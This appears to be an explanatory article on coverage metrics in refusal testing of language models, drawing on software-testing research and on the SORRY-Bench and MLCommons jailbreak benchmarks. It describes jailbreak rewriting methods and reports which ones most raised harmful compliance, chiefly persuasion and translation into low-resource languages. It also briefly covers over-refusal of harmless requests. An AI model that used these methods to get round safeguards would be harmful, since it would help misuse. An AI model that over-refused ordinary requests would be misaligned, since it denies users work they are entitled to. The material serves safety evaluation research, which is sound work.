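# Coverage metrics for testing whether language models refuse harmful requests

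## Requests, rewrites and what a coverage figure counts

A coverage metric is the share of a planned list of items that a set of tests has reached. Software engineers have used such metrics for decades to judge how thoroughly they have tested a program. Researchers now apply them to tests of whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, refuse requests that the developer disallows, such as requests for help with a violent crime. The tester takes a set of disallowed requests, rewrites each in many ways, sends the rewrites to the model and calculates what percentage of the planned items the tests have reached. It is harder to determine whether a high percentage goes with reliable refusal.

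### How a model comes to refuse

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, and it learns to refuse requests in the training that follows. Developers show the model examples of good responses, then have people rate its outputs and adjust it towards the highly rated ones. This use of ratings is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international expert review, describes it as the principal method.

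Some of the training examples pair a disallowed request with a refusal. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split these refusals into a stock refusal sentence and a reason for refusing, and found that the stock sentences lead models to rely on surface cues. Such a model may refuse "Where can I shoot a good photo?" because of the word "shoot". Training on the reasons alone reduced over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, and kept safety at a comparable level. Developers also watch for the opposite error, complying with harmful requests. Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely over-refused but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

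Testers rewrite harmful requests because a change in wording might remove a refusal that was wanted, just as a single word can trigger one that wasn't. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) gives this idea some support, reporting that a model's internal representation of a request as harmful is distinct from its representation of refusing. A tester who sees only the response cannot tell whether the model failed to recognize the harm or recognized it and answered anyway.

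Developers also create attacks and train the model to handle them, which is called adversarial training. This requires specific examples of failure, so developers fix known failures while attackers look for new ones. This matters for coverage because a list of known rewrites can serve as both a test plan and training material.

Deployed products add further layers of protection. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post about a model with strong hacking abilities, describes trained refusals as one layer alongside classifiers (automated systems that screen for misuse) and later detection of abuse. The layers are sometimes hard to tell apart from outside the product. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a system that sends requests that trip a classifier to a less capable model. A tester could therefore record a safe outcome on a request that the original model would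 have answered. Anyone who reports a refusal rate has to specify whether they tested the model or the whole product.

### How a refusal test runs

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it would refuse if asked plainly. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines it by intent, as a direct prompting attack meant to circumvent restrictions on a model's output, and gives two general reasons why hand-made jailbreaks work. First, the training to follow a user's instructions conflicts with the training to refuse. Second, safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than the training that gave the model its abilities, so there are inputs the model understands but never learned to refuse. Translating a request into a less common language can produce such an input. Testing many kinds of rewriting is, in effect, a search for these inputs.

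*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test in symbols. The base request P is a disallowed request in plain words. A transformation τ turns it into a new input, τ(P). The target system L, with its settings fixed, produces a response R = L(τ(P)). A judge J, which may be a person, a program or another model, returns 1 if the response counts as compliance and 0 otherwise. The judge assesses the response against P rather than τ(P), because the test is meant to measure whether the system complied with the original request. The attack success rate is the number of 1s divided by the number of attempts.

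Testers have choices to make in each part of that recipe. The settings of L include the operator's standing instructions, which come before the conversation, and the amount of randomness in the model's choice of words. An attempt can mean one try or several, and the success rate over several tries is at least as high as the rate for any one of them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) puts the success rate of sophisticated attackers at around half when they have ten tries. Testers must also decide what counts as compliance. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with 440 base requests and 20 kinds of rewriting, counts any response with substantial content that helps with the request, even if it includes disclaimers.

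A recent test shows the whole sequence. Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, took 97 base requests about violence, self-harm and discrimination and put them to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Asked plainly, Claude refused 94 and GPT-5.5 refused 93. The researchers then applied seven rewriting rules, among them paraphrase, the substitution of near-synonyms and a switch from first to third person, and kept 1,836 rewrites. Three judge models voted on each response. They flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the plain request and complied with a rewrite of it, about 9% of the 3,417 attempts that could have produced such a change. Human reviewers upheld 19 of the 312, which brings the rate down to about 0.6%. (The true figure could be somewhat higher, since nobody reviewed the responses that the judges had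 passed as refusals.)

Part of that gap came from the rewrites. A rewrite is supposed to keep what the request asks for, and 134 of 150 sampled rewrites did. Among the 312 flagged cases, reviewers agreed that the harmful intent had survived in only 88. The share is lower there because models usually answer a rewrite that has become harmless, so these rewrites are overrepresented among the apparent failures.

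### Coverage and success measure different things

The idea of a coverage criterion comes from software testing. In 1975, John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart asked "what properties of a program must be exercised to constitute a 'thorough' test" (quoted in *Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries*, 2021). They wanted passing a thorough test to imply that the program had no errors. Everyday criteria are weaker. Statement coverage is the percentage of a program's statements that ran during the tests, and branch coverage does the same for the points where the program chooses between paths.

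All of these share one form. In the formal definition in *Generic and Effective Specification of Structural Test Objectives* (2016), a criterion is a systematic way of deriving a set of test objectives from a program, and the score is the number of objectives that the tests cover divided by the number in the set. For refusal testing the same definition reads:

coverage = items exercised ÷ items listed

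The items can be rewriting rules, topics, combinations of the two or anything else a tester can write down. The numerator depends on the test suite (all the inputs in the test) and the denominator on the tester's list, so the model's answers don't affect the fraction.

The attack success rate is the number of disallowed answers divided by the number of attempts, so it can change independently of coverage. One suite can reach every item on its list without drawing out a disallowed answer, while another reaches a twentieth of its list and succeeds on half of its attempts. *A Brief Survey on Oracle-based Test Adequacy Metrics* (2022) points out that software tests that run every line of a program score 100% code coverage even if they check none of the results. The equivalent in refusal testing would be to send every rewrite on the list without reading the responses.

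Moshood and colleagues report coverage separately from test results. They found 56 safety claims in the documents that the developers published with the two models, and judged that 29 could be tested with prompts. At least one of their base requests applied to 17 of the 29, so coverage was 59%. For 11 of the 29, complying with a rewrite after refusing the plain request would count as evidence against the claim. Two of the 11 had no applicable request, and the researchers report these as "not covered". For the other nine, they report confirmed counterexamples to six and "no counterexample observed" for three, which is weaker than saying those three claims are true. Coverage of this group was 9 of 11, or 82%, and would have been the same if they had found no counterexamples.

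OpenAI's post on Astra reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests on a set of hacking-related jailbreak tests, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. These percentages compare the two models on one set of tests, but they don't measure how wide a range of techniques the set covers.

### Two meanings of mutation

People who test refusals often call a rewrite a mutation, but the word already has a settled meaning in software, where mutation testing alters the program. An engineer makes many copies of working code, puts one small fault in each (such as changing a plus sign to a minus), and runs the same tests on every copy. If a test fails on a copy, the tests have "killed" that mutant. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) gives the usual score, killed mutants divided by all mutants. A high score is direct evidence that the tests notice faults,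 at least those like the planted ones.

Refusal testing changes the input and leaves the model as it is. A mutation operator here is a named rule for rewriting a request while keeping what it asks for, such as translation or a change of style. Moshood and colleagues call their method mutation testing, though all seven of their operators change the wording of prompts rather than the model. The shared name can mislead, because a tester who has used all 20 of 20 operators still doesn't know whether the suite would catch a model with weakened refusals. A counterpart to the software score would require weakening a model's refusals on purpose, in many small ways, and counting how many of the weakened versions the suite exposed.

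### A worked example

Suppose a tester has ten base requests, 20 mutation operators and five syntactic contexts. A syntactic context is the grammatical or document form in which the request sits, for example a question, a command or a code comment. One request, one operator and one context together make a cell, and there are 10 × 20 × 5 = 1,000 cells. The tester runs 300 tests, each in a different cell. Coverage is 30%. (If the 300 tests had crowded into 100 cells, it would be 10%.)

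Real attackers often use two techniques at once, so the tester decides to list combined attacks as well. Twenty operators form 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 unordered pairs. With ten requests and five contexts, that adds 190 × 10 × 5 = 9,500 cells. Each of the 300 tests used a single operator, so they cover none of the new cells. Coverage falls to 300 out of 10,500, or 2.9%, although the tests and the model are unchanged. The order of the operators may matter too, since translating a text and then changing its style can give a different result from doing the reverse. Counting ordered pairs adds 19,000 cells instead of 9,500. Pairwise testing, a method from software testing, partly remedies this growth by covering many pairs of settings in each test.

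The figure can also go up if the tester lists less. Suppose the 300 tests cover every combination of request and operator at least once, in one or two contexts each. The same tests then produce all of the following scores.

| What the tester lists | Items listed | Items reached | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| Requests with operators | 200 | 200 | 100% |
| Requests with operators and contexts | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
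| As above, plus unordered pairs of operators | 10,500 | 300 | 2.9% |
| As above, with ordered pairs instead | 20,000 | 300 | 1.5% |

Every row is correct, so a coverage figure is nearly meaningless without the list it was measured against. The problem is old. In an example from *Adaptive Testing for Specification Coverage* (2020), two tests of one system cover 60% of the states in its specification and 36% of the transitions between them.

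A test suite can also cover every item on a list and miss whatever the list omits. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical booking system whose tests reach 100% code coverage but check only that customers can make and cancel bookings, leaving refunds untested. Lists of attacks have the same limit. The safety organisation FAR.AI, in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), ties its minimum standard for safeguards to a designated set of readily accessible jailbreaks, so what the standard covers depends on which jailbreaks are in the set. OpenAI re-runs the jailbreaks from its earlier rounds of testing on each new model, which guards against old failures coming back but does not sample new ones.

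A cell counts as covered after one test, though the same request, operator and context can be worded in a great many ways. Responses to the same wording also vary. When Moshood and colleagues sent the rewrites behind their 312 flagged cases four more times, the judges labelled about four in five of the new responses as compliant and the rest as refusals. A tester who tests such a cell only once could therefore record either result.

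### What the evidence has to settle

Coverage is still useful for planning, because a list with its gaps marked shows a tester what to test next. Stronger uses of the figure depend on the answers to three questions about models.

A fair trial of whether higher coverage finds more failures holds the number of tests fixed, because more tests will usually find more failures however the tester arranges them. With 300 tests, the tester in the example could run one in each of 300 cells, or use only the three operators that have worked best so far and reach at most 15% of the grid. If the narrower plan finds more failures, coverage was a poor guide to finding them.

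If the model refuses in all 300 tested cells, it may well also refuse in the 700 untested cells, which use the same operators. It is less clear that it would refuse for the 9,500 pairs, and even less clear for techniques that nobody has listed. Those unlisted techniques may pose most of the danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists established jailbreak techniques and notes that many leading models now resist most of them, but that people keep finding new ones.

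If two developers each report 30% coverage and a 2% attack success rate on their own lists, a customer can't use those figures to choose between their models. A shared list would help, but only partly. If one developer has trained its model on the operators in that list and the other hasn't, the first model will do better on the test but may be no harder to jailbreak by other methods.

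## Studies of ordinary software and small neural networks

Software engineers have asked since at least the 1990s whether test suites with higher coverage find more faults. For code, the answer is a qualified yes that depends heavily on how studies account for the number of tests.

### Code coverage and the number of tests

In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) studied five open-source Java programs, the largest about 724,000 lines long, and their developers' tests. They created 31,000 test suites by drawing random subsets of those tests, 1,000 at each of several sizes from 3 to 3,000 tests. For each suite, they recorded the code coverage and the share of mutants (copies of the program with one planted fault) that it detected.

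They measured the link with Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely the suites' ranking by coverage matches their ranking by faults found. Across suites of all sizes, τ was between 0.79 and 0.95. But larger suites run more code and detect more mutants simply because they contain more tests. Among suites of equal size, the correlation always fell, though by varying amounts. For Apache POI, a library that handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. For Joda Time, a library for dates, it fell from at least 0.80 to about zero.

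Inozemtseva and Holmes also tried two criteria stricter than statement coverage, one of them close to what US aviation rules require for the most critical aircraft software. Neither helped, and suites that scored high on one of the three criteria scored high on the others too. They concluded that low coverage can point to neglected parts of a program, but that high coverage doesn't show that a suite is good at finding faults. However, their random suites seldom reached very high coverage, and some older studies had seen a benefit only at that level.

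Gopinath and colleagues studied 250 Java projects in a paper published the same year. They found a strong correlation between statement coverage and mutants detected, and suite size added nothing to the prediction. In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) tried to explain the conflict. They argue that coverage and suite size rise together, so fixing one removes much of the variation in the other, and the remaining correlation has to be weaker even if coverage matters. They add that drawing exactly 100 tests at random doesn't resemble anything a developer does.

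They instead built suites the way a tester who cared about coverage would. Starting from the developers' tests for 231 real faults, they went through the tests in random order and kept one only if it reached something new. They did this 100 times per fault and compared each suite with random suites containing the same number of tests. On average, the suites built for coverage were more likely to expose the fault. This comparison also holds the number of tests equal, but it uses coverage to choose which test to add next, whereas Inozemtseva and Holmes used it to rank existing suites. Coverage seems to work fairly well for choosing tests but poorly for ranking suites.

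A coverage criterion no longer helps in choosing further tests once a suite has reached every item. Chen and colleagues took test suites that had exposed a fault and reduced them to smaller suites that still had full coverage. Many of the smaller suites no longer exposed the fault.

Code coverage also doesn't measure whether required code is missing. Tambon and colleagues describe a function that should average the whole numbers from n to m and return −1 if n is greater than m. If a faulty version leaves out the −1 case, two tests can run every statement without revealing the fault, and a third test that does reveal it adds no coverage. They instead split the written task description into separate requirements and count how many the tests address. Tests built to raise this score found 49% and 57% of the faults in two sets of programming problems, compared with 18% and 24% for tests built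 to raise code coverage.

That result is encouraging for lists drawn from a written specification, such as the developers' safety claims that Moshood and colleagues used. But the approach needs a specification that can be split into separate requirements, and that is easier to do for a short function than for a policy on harmful requests.

### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

The 31,000-suite study counted mutants, so its results are reliable only to the extent that mutants can substitute for the faults programmers make by accident. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) checked this in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, using 357 faults that developers had found and fixed in five Java programs. For each fault, they built pairs of test suites that differed only in whether they included the test that exposes the fault. If mutants resemble real faults,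 the suite with that test should also detect more mutants.

It did for 73% of the faults. Statement coverage was less sensitive than the mutation score, rising in 46% of the 480 pairs compared with 75%. The mutation score was also the better predictor in a separate comparison of about 35,000 automatically generated suites.

Just and colleagues then examined the other 95 faults by hand. They judged that stronger or additional mutation operators could have imitated 32 of them, but they could think of no suitable operator for the remaining 63, more than a sixth of all the faults. In 37 of those 63, the programmer had got the algorithm wrong, a kind of mistake that small edits to correct code don't reproduce. Operator lists in refusal testing also consist mostly of small, nameable changes, so they may miss attacks that use a different strategy altogether.

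Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, repeated the comparison with suite size held fixed, which Just and colleagues had not done. They used 231 of the same Java faults and 68 faults from C programs, and drew 10,000 suites at each of 20 sizes. Most correlations between mutation score and fault detection were between 0.35 and 0.75 when suite sizes were mixed, but dropped to roughly 0.05 to 0.20 when size was fixed. One reason is that fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real fault, so the rest added noise to the score.

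Yet suites in the top tenth by mutation score found more faults than random suites of the same size. Where the difference was statistically significant, the average improvement was 11% for the Java faults and 46% for the C faults. There was no significant improvement for 93 of the 231 Java faults and 9 of the 68 C faults. Reaching a very high score can therefore be worthwhile even if the score ranks ordinary suites poorly.

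Chen and colleagues show that some of the weakness in those correlations is arithmetic. A suite either exposes a given fault or it doesn't. If K of the N available tests expose the fault, the chance that a random suite of n tests contains at least one of them is

p = 1 − C(N − K, n) ÷ C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For one fault, 23 of 6,068 tests exposed it, and a suite with a tenth of the tests had a 91% chance of including one. With so few suites missing the fault, there is little variation for any score to predict. Chen and colleagues calculate that the correlation could not exceed about 0.56 in this case, however good the score. (This objection doesn't apply to Inozemtseva and Holmes, who measured a share of mutants rather than a yes or no.)

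A well-defended language model would also make a weak correlation between coverage and failures found hard to interpret, because it would comply with so few harmful prompts that most small test suites would find no failures.

### Combinations of settings

Coverage has a stronger record where the items are combinations of settings. A device with 20 controls and 10 positions for each has 10²⁰ possible configurations, far too many to test. Combinatorial testing has a smaller goal, which is that every combination of values for any two settings, or any three or more, should occur in at least one test. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, give the number of combinations to cover. For k settings with v values each, taken n at a time, it is

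C(k, n) × vⁿ

The 20-control device has 190 pairs of controls, and each pair has 100 possible combinations of settings, which makes 19,000 combinations to cover. Each test sets all 20 controls, so it covers one combination for each of the 190 pairs. Covering all 19,000 therefore takes at least 100 tests, and Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) report in *Combinatorial Software Testing* that 180 carefully built tests are enough.

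They also give an example small enough to check by eye. An application has to run on two operating systems, two makes of processor and two versions of the internet protocol, which makes eight configurations and 12 pairs of values. Four tests cover all 12 pairs. The table shows which protocol to use in each of the four:

| Operating system | Test with an Intel processor | Test with an AMD processor |
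|---|---|---|
| Windows | IPv4 | IPv6 |
| Linux | IPv6 | IPv4 |

No test combines Windows, Intel and IPv6, so the tests would miss a fault that needs all three. Whether that matters depends on how many settings must usually combine to cause a failure. Researchers at NIST and NASA studied failure records to find out.

Kuhn and colleagues studied 329 error reports from a NASA system that stores scientific data. A single value triggered 67% of the failures, and one or two values triggered 93%. The researchers compared these figures with earlier counts. Among 109 recalls of medical devices, testing all pairs of values would have detected 97% of the reported flaws, and the most complex failure needed four conditions. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of failures, and none needed more than six. Testing pairs worked less well on the planning software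 of NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft, where it caught over 80% of the bugs in two categories but only about half of the engine and interface bugs.

NIST has since extended the count to thousands of failure reports and again found no failure that needed more than six variables, according to its *Our Research Program*. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this pattern the interaction rule and says that testing all four-way to six-way combinations gives very strong assurance, though no guarantee. The records are biased because they contain only failures that somebody noticed and could explain. The 109 medical recalls came from a set of 342, and the other 233 gave too little detail to count the conditions. Any of these systems could still contain an undiscovered fault that needs eight conditions.

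In each of ten commercial projects, one team chose tests by its usual methods while another tested the same application with a pairwise tool. *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports that the pairwise teams found 2.4 times as many defects per hour and 13% more defects in total. Justin Hunter, who ran the trial and co-wrote the article, founded a company that sells combinatorial testing tools.

The interaction rule may come from the way people write programs. SBA Research (2019), a research centre in Vienna, presents a count of 7,685 branching conditions in avionics software. The number of variables in a condition had much the same distribution as the number of settings involved in failures of untested software. A program that fails only when three settings occur together probably has a place in its code that depends on all three, and programmers seldom write conditions with many variables.

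### What language lacks

Kuhn and colleagues make their argument on the condition that each setting has a few discrete values and the program's behaviour doesn't depend on complicated sequences of events. If a setting can take any value in a range, testers divide the range into classes and assume that one value from each class represents the rest.

Prompts have no natural division into settings, but a tester can define some, as in the earlier example with ten requests, 20 mutation operators and five syntactic contexts. Pairwise testing saves effort there, because 200 well-chosen tests cover every pair of items from different lists, while the full grid needs 1,000. But each test tries only one of the many possible wordings of its combination, and a model's responses to the same wording vary. Conversations are also sequences of events, in which an earlier message can change the response to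 a later one.

Most of the saving in tests disappears when attacks are combined. Each test of the 20-control device covers 190 pairs because every control is always in some position, whereas a prompt built with two of 20 attack operators covers only one of the 190 pairs. Covering many pairs at once would mean applying many operators to the same request, and little of the request may be left after 10 or 15 rewrites. Some operators also can't be used together, such as translating the whole text into two different languages.

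*Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* proposes using the share of untested combinations of settings to help estimate the risk that remains after testing. That share is well defined when the settings are fixed, but with prompts, the tester can change it by rewriting the list of items to combine.

### Neuron coverage

A neural network offers another finite thing to count. It consists of a fixed number of neurons, units that each turn the numbers they receive into an output number. Ordinary code coverage says almost nothing about such a network, since nearly any input runs all of its code and only the numbers differ. DeepXplore, a 2017 system for testing neural networks, therefore introduced neuron coverage, which Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, define as the proportion of neurons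 that a test suite activates above a threshold:

neuron coverage = neurons whose output passes the threshold on at least one test input ÷ all neurons

If a network has 1,000 neurons and a set of photographs pushes 700 of them past the threshold at least once, coverage is 70%. A lower threshold would give a higher figure for the same photographs. DeepXplore combined this measure with a search for inputs on which several similar networks disagree, because at least one of them must then be wrong. Later criteria divide each neuron's range of outputs into sections and count the sections reached, or use only the most active neurons.

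Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested whether raising neuron coverage improves a test suite. They took existing methods for making adversarial inputs, which are altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them, and added a term that favoured activating more neurons. The suites with higher coverage exposed fewer defects. Their inputs also looked less natural, and the networks' predictions on them were more skewed towards particular classes.

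In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), Li and colleagues had already offered an explanation for earlier, better results. The methods that reported high coverage and many faults also searched for adversarial inputs, and they thought this search, rather than the coverage, had probably found the faults. Studies of ordinary software have a similar problem with suite size, which rises along with coverage, so researchers can mistake its effect for that of coverage.

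Researchers have responded mainly by proposing new criteria. One, called neural coverage, uses the distribution of the neurons' outputs instead of counting how many pass a threshold. Zhou and colleagues have since applied it and several others to language models. The experiment by Harel-Canada and colleagues doesn't settle whether the new criteria are better, since it tested the original measure as a target for generating inputs. It does show that a finite list of things to cover, drawn from the system itself, can be of little use for finding faults. A test has to run a faulty line of code to reveal the fault, but a misclassification usually depends on many neurons together, all of which may have been active in earlier tests that the network passed.

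### Assumptions that refusal testing would have to meet

The favourable results for software depend on a finite structure that exists independently of the tester, such as a program's branches or a device's controls. Two testers who count these will get the same total. Testers write their own lists of mutation operators, however, so these lists differ from one tester to another.

Failures must also group by operator for an unused operator to mark a real gap in testing. For example, a model that complies with one translated request should be likely to comply with others. If failures don't group this way, filling empty cells may do no better than adding the same number of tests at random. Researchers can check this for refusal, and the comparison that Chen and colleagues made for code would be a good template.

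The software studies also mostly assume that nobody is choosing inputs to make the program fail. Their faults come from recalls, bug trackers and development records. Attackers don't necessarily need more complicated combinations. NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* includes data on network security, and no failure there needed more than six conditions either. But attackers make rare combinations occur more often. In the NASA system, tests of all pairs would have left 7% of the known failures untriggered. Scientists storing data might go years without triggering one of these, but an attacker needs only one and can use it repeatedly and share it.

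## Benchmarks that apply a list of rewrites to fixed requests

Two public benchmarks provide data for checking whether a model's failures group by mutation operator. SORRY-Bench, by Xie and colleagues, applies 20 operators to 440 base requests. The industry consortium MLCommons applies its own list of attacks to 1,200 requests. Every model that completes either test receives every listed combination of request and rewrite, so coverage is always 100% and can't explain differences between those models' results.

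### How SORRY-Bench chose its requests

Xie and colleagues started from ten earlier sets of test requests, each with its own categories. They merged the categories and divided the vague ones, splitting "illegal activities", for example, into fraud, animal-related crimes and others. They then used GPT-4 to sort the existing requests into the new categories. Four of the researchers read every request that didn't fit a category and decided whether to add or divide one, and they repeated the process until all four agreed to stop. Of the resulting 44 categories, 24 cover hate speech and help with crimes or torts (civil wrongs), and five cover advice that normally calls for a qualified professional, such as legal advice.

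This procedure checks the categories only against requests that earlier researchers had thought of. A harmful topic missing from all ten sets could be missing from the 44 categories too.

The earlier sets were also lopsided, with about three times as many requests about fraud as about self-harm. An average over such a set mostly describes how a model behaves on the popular topics. Xie and colleagues gave each category ten requests and wrote new ones where the earlier sets had too few. Only 26 of the 440 are identical to a request in those sets. (An earlier version of SORRY-Bench had 450 requests in 45 categories, and results for the two versions shouldn't be mixed.)

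Having ten requests per category also gives each category the same weight, 1/44 or about 2.3% of the overall score. A model that complied only with requests for the five kinds of professional advice would have the same compliance rate, 5/44 or 11%, as a model that complied only with requests for help with five kinds of serious crime. In practice, models complied much more often with requests on the milder topics. Most models gave legal advice, while average compliance was 9% to 11% for harassment, child-related crimes and sexual crimes.

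Some of the compliance reflects policy rather than failure. GPT-4o usually answered requests for advice about adult content, which most earlier OpenAI models refused, and OpenAI's guidelines of May 2024 permit such answers. Xie and colleagues expect developers to look only at the categories they care about, and don't assume that every developer forbids all 44 topics. A balanced set suits that purpose, but each category's rate is coarse because a single response changes it by ten points.

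Weighting the categories by severity would require a scale of harm, and weighting them by frequency would require records of what people ask. Equal weights require neither, which is probably the best argument for them. They work well enough for finding a model's weak categories, but they make the overall rate a poor summary of risk.

### Results by kind of rewrite

Xie and colleagues tested 56 models, most of them from 2023 and 2024, on the 440 base requests. Claude 2 and Gemini 1.5 complied with fewer than 10%, while eight models complied with more than half. Newer models weren't always stricter. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 complied with 12% of the requests and the same size of Llama 3 with 35%, while the rate for Google's Gemini fell from 33% to 7% between versions.

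All the base requests are commands. Six of the 20 operators change the style, by turning the command into a question or by using slang, an uncommon dialect, technical terms, role play or misspellings. Five add persuasion, such as a logical argument or an expert's endorsement. Four encode the text, and five translate it into Malayalam, Tamil, Marathi, Chinese or French. Applying each operator to each request gives 8,800 rewrites. Computing costs limited this part of the study to eight models, so operator coverage is zero for the other 48.

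Six of the researchers labelled 7,040 of the responses by hand as compliance or refusal, half from plain requests and half from rewrites. They used 2,640 of the labels to train a small language model to judge responses and the other 4,400 to check it. Its agreement with the human labels was 0.81, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The table gives compliance rates for four of the eight models. The family averages are calculated from the change that Xie and colleagues report for each operator.

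| Model | Plain request | Style | Persuasion | Encoding | Translation | All 20 operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 40% | 90% | 25% | 30% | 47% |
| Gemma 7B | 18% | 21% | 78% | 0% | 56% | 40% |
| Vicuna 7B | 35% | 38% | 71% | 3% | 26% | 36% |
| Mistral 7B | 67% | 71% | 83% | 1% | 42% | 53% |

Persuasion had by far the most consistent effect. Across five techniques and eight models, compliance rose in 39 of 40 results, by as much as 67 percentage points, and didn't change in the other.

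Style changes had less effect. Technical terms raised compliance by 8 to 19 points in every model, but slang and dialect raised it in some models and lowered it in others. Role play added about 30 points for Mistral and almost nothing for several others.

The effect of translation depended on the language and the model. Translating requests into Chinese or French changed compliance by at most 15 points, usually upwards. Malayalam, Tamil and Marathi raised it by 20 to 60 points in GPT-3.5, Gemma and the two Llama 3 models, and lowered it by 20 to 58 points in Vicuna, Mistral and a third small model, OpenChat. GPT-4o's compliance barely changed in any of the five languages.

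The averages in the last column hide most of this. Persuasion doubled Vicuna's compliance and encoding almost eliminated it, yet Vicuna complied with 36% of rewrites overall, close to its 35% for plain requests. By this measure, Mistral appears safer when requests are rewritten than when they are plain. GPT-4o complied with fewer than half as many plain requests as Mistral did, but with more of the persuasive rewrites. Anyone choosing between these two models would need to know which kinds of rewriting their users are likely to try.

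### Rewrites that a model cannot read

Gemma's 0% for encoded requests is weak evidence of its ability to refuse. Xie and colleagues found that most of the models couldn't understand or carry out encoded requests and often replied with nonsense. SORRY-Bench counts nonsense as a refusal because it contains nothing that helps with the request. It also counts repeating the request back as a refusal, which some models did after translation.

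An encoding preserves the request exactly, because anyone who knows the cipher can recover every word. But if the model doesn't know the cipher, the test doesn't show whether it would refuse the request if it understood it. NIST's second explanation for jailbreaks, described earlier, doesn't cover this case, because it concerns inputs that a model understands but hasn't learned to refuse.

The observed rate combines two quantities:

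compliance rate = share of requests understood × share of understood requests complied with

A model that can decode 4% of encoded requests and complies with half of those has a compliance rate of 2%. If its successor can decode 90% and also complies with half, the rate is 45%, although the successor is no more willing to help. GPT-4o may have been somewhere between these two cases. Two of the four encodings raised its compliance, by 12 and 16 points, while the other two lowered it by 20 and 30. Xie and colleagues suggest that its better grasp of complex instructions explains the increases. Models have become much more capable since 2024, so low compliance with encoded requests that year is weak evidence about current models.

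A tester can check for this by encoding some harmless requests in the same way. If the model can't answer those either, the tester should record the cell as untested rather than as a refusal. For a model that can't read any of the four encodings, this lowers operator coverage from 20 out of 20 to 16 out of 20, or 80%. Leaving out the encodings also raises Mistral's average compliance with rewrites from 53% to 66%, about the same as for plain requests.

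Persuasive rewrites carry the opposite risk. The model can read them, but the added argument may change the request. Xie and colleagues saw responses to persuasive rewrites that listed points and looked like compliance but didn't fulfil the base request. The human labellers counted these as refusals. If the judge learned to do the same, rewrites that drift from the original request should lower measured compliance, and the large effect of persuasion is probably real. An automatic judge that only checked whether the response looked helpful would exaggerate the effect.

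### What a saturated request can still measure

Stanford's AIMS lab has reanalysed human-labelled SORRY-Bench responses from 31 models. Its sample has 450 requests with 16 responses each, or 7,200 in total. The current version also has 16 labels per request, but 7,040 in total, so the sample almost certainly comes from the earlier version, which had 450 requests. The lab marks the benchmark as saturated, meaning that models' scores have bunched together near one end of the scale. It also reports that 8 of the 31 models "answered every item alike".

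The lab fitted a Rasch model, a standard method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the person taking a test and the difficulty of each question together. Here the language models take the test, and the chance of a correct response is

p = σ(θ − z + c)

where θ belongs to the language model, z to the request and c, presumably, to the condition, such as a style of rewriting. The function σ turns any number into a probability. If the sum in brackets is 0, p is 50%, and if it is 2, p is 88%. For a language model whose responses are all correct, a higher θ always fits the data slightly better, so there is no best finite estimate. If they are all incorrect, the same happens in the other direction. The method can't rank two models that both have perfect scores.

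Uniform answers in this sample don't establish that those eight models would respond the same way to everything. The sample includes fewer than 3% of the roughly 265,000 combinations of the 31 models, 450 requests and 19 conditions.

A saturated request, which every current model refuses, can't help rank those models, but it can show a developer whether retraining has changed a model. If the retrained model complies with the request, something has weakened its refusals.

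A request that a model reliably refuses in its plain form is a good starting point for rewrites, because if the model complies with a rewritten version, the rewriting is the likely cause. A request for legal advice that nearly every model answers is useless for testing jailbreaks because there is no refusal to get past.

A good score may also reflect training on similar rewrites. In *MAGIC* (2026), Wen, He and colleagues used the 440 requests and 8,800 rewrites to help train an attacking model that rewrites requests, and then trained a second model to refuse the first model's rewrites. Results on the public list may therefore overstate how well a model trained this way refuses other kinds of rewrites.

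### The resilience gap

MLCommons already had a general safety benchmark, AILuminate, when it began testing jailbreaks. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing v0.5 of the Jailbreak Benchmark from MLCommons*, took 1,200 of its requests in 12 hazard categories. They sent each one to a model in its plain form and again after applying each attack on their list. The headline measure is

resilience gap = safe rate on plain requests − safe rate on rewritten requests

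where the safe rate is the share of responses that don't violate the benchmark's rules. In an example from MLCommons, a model whose safe rate falls from 80% to 60% has a gap of 20 percentage points.

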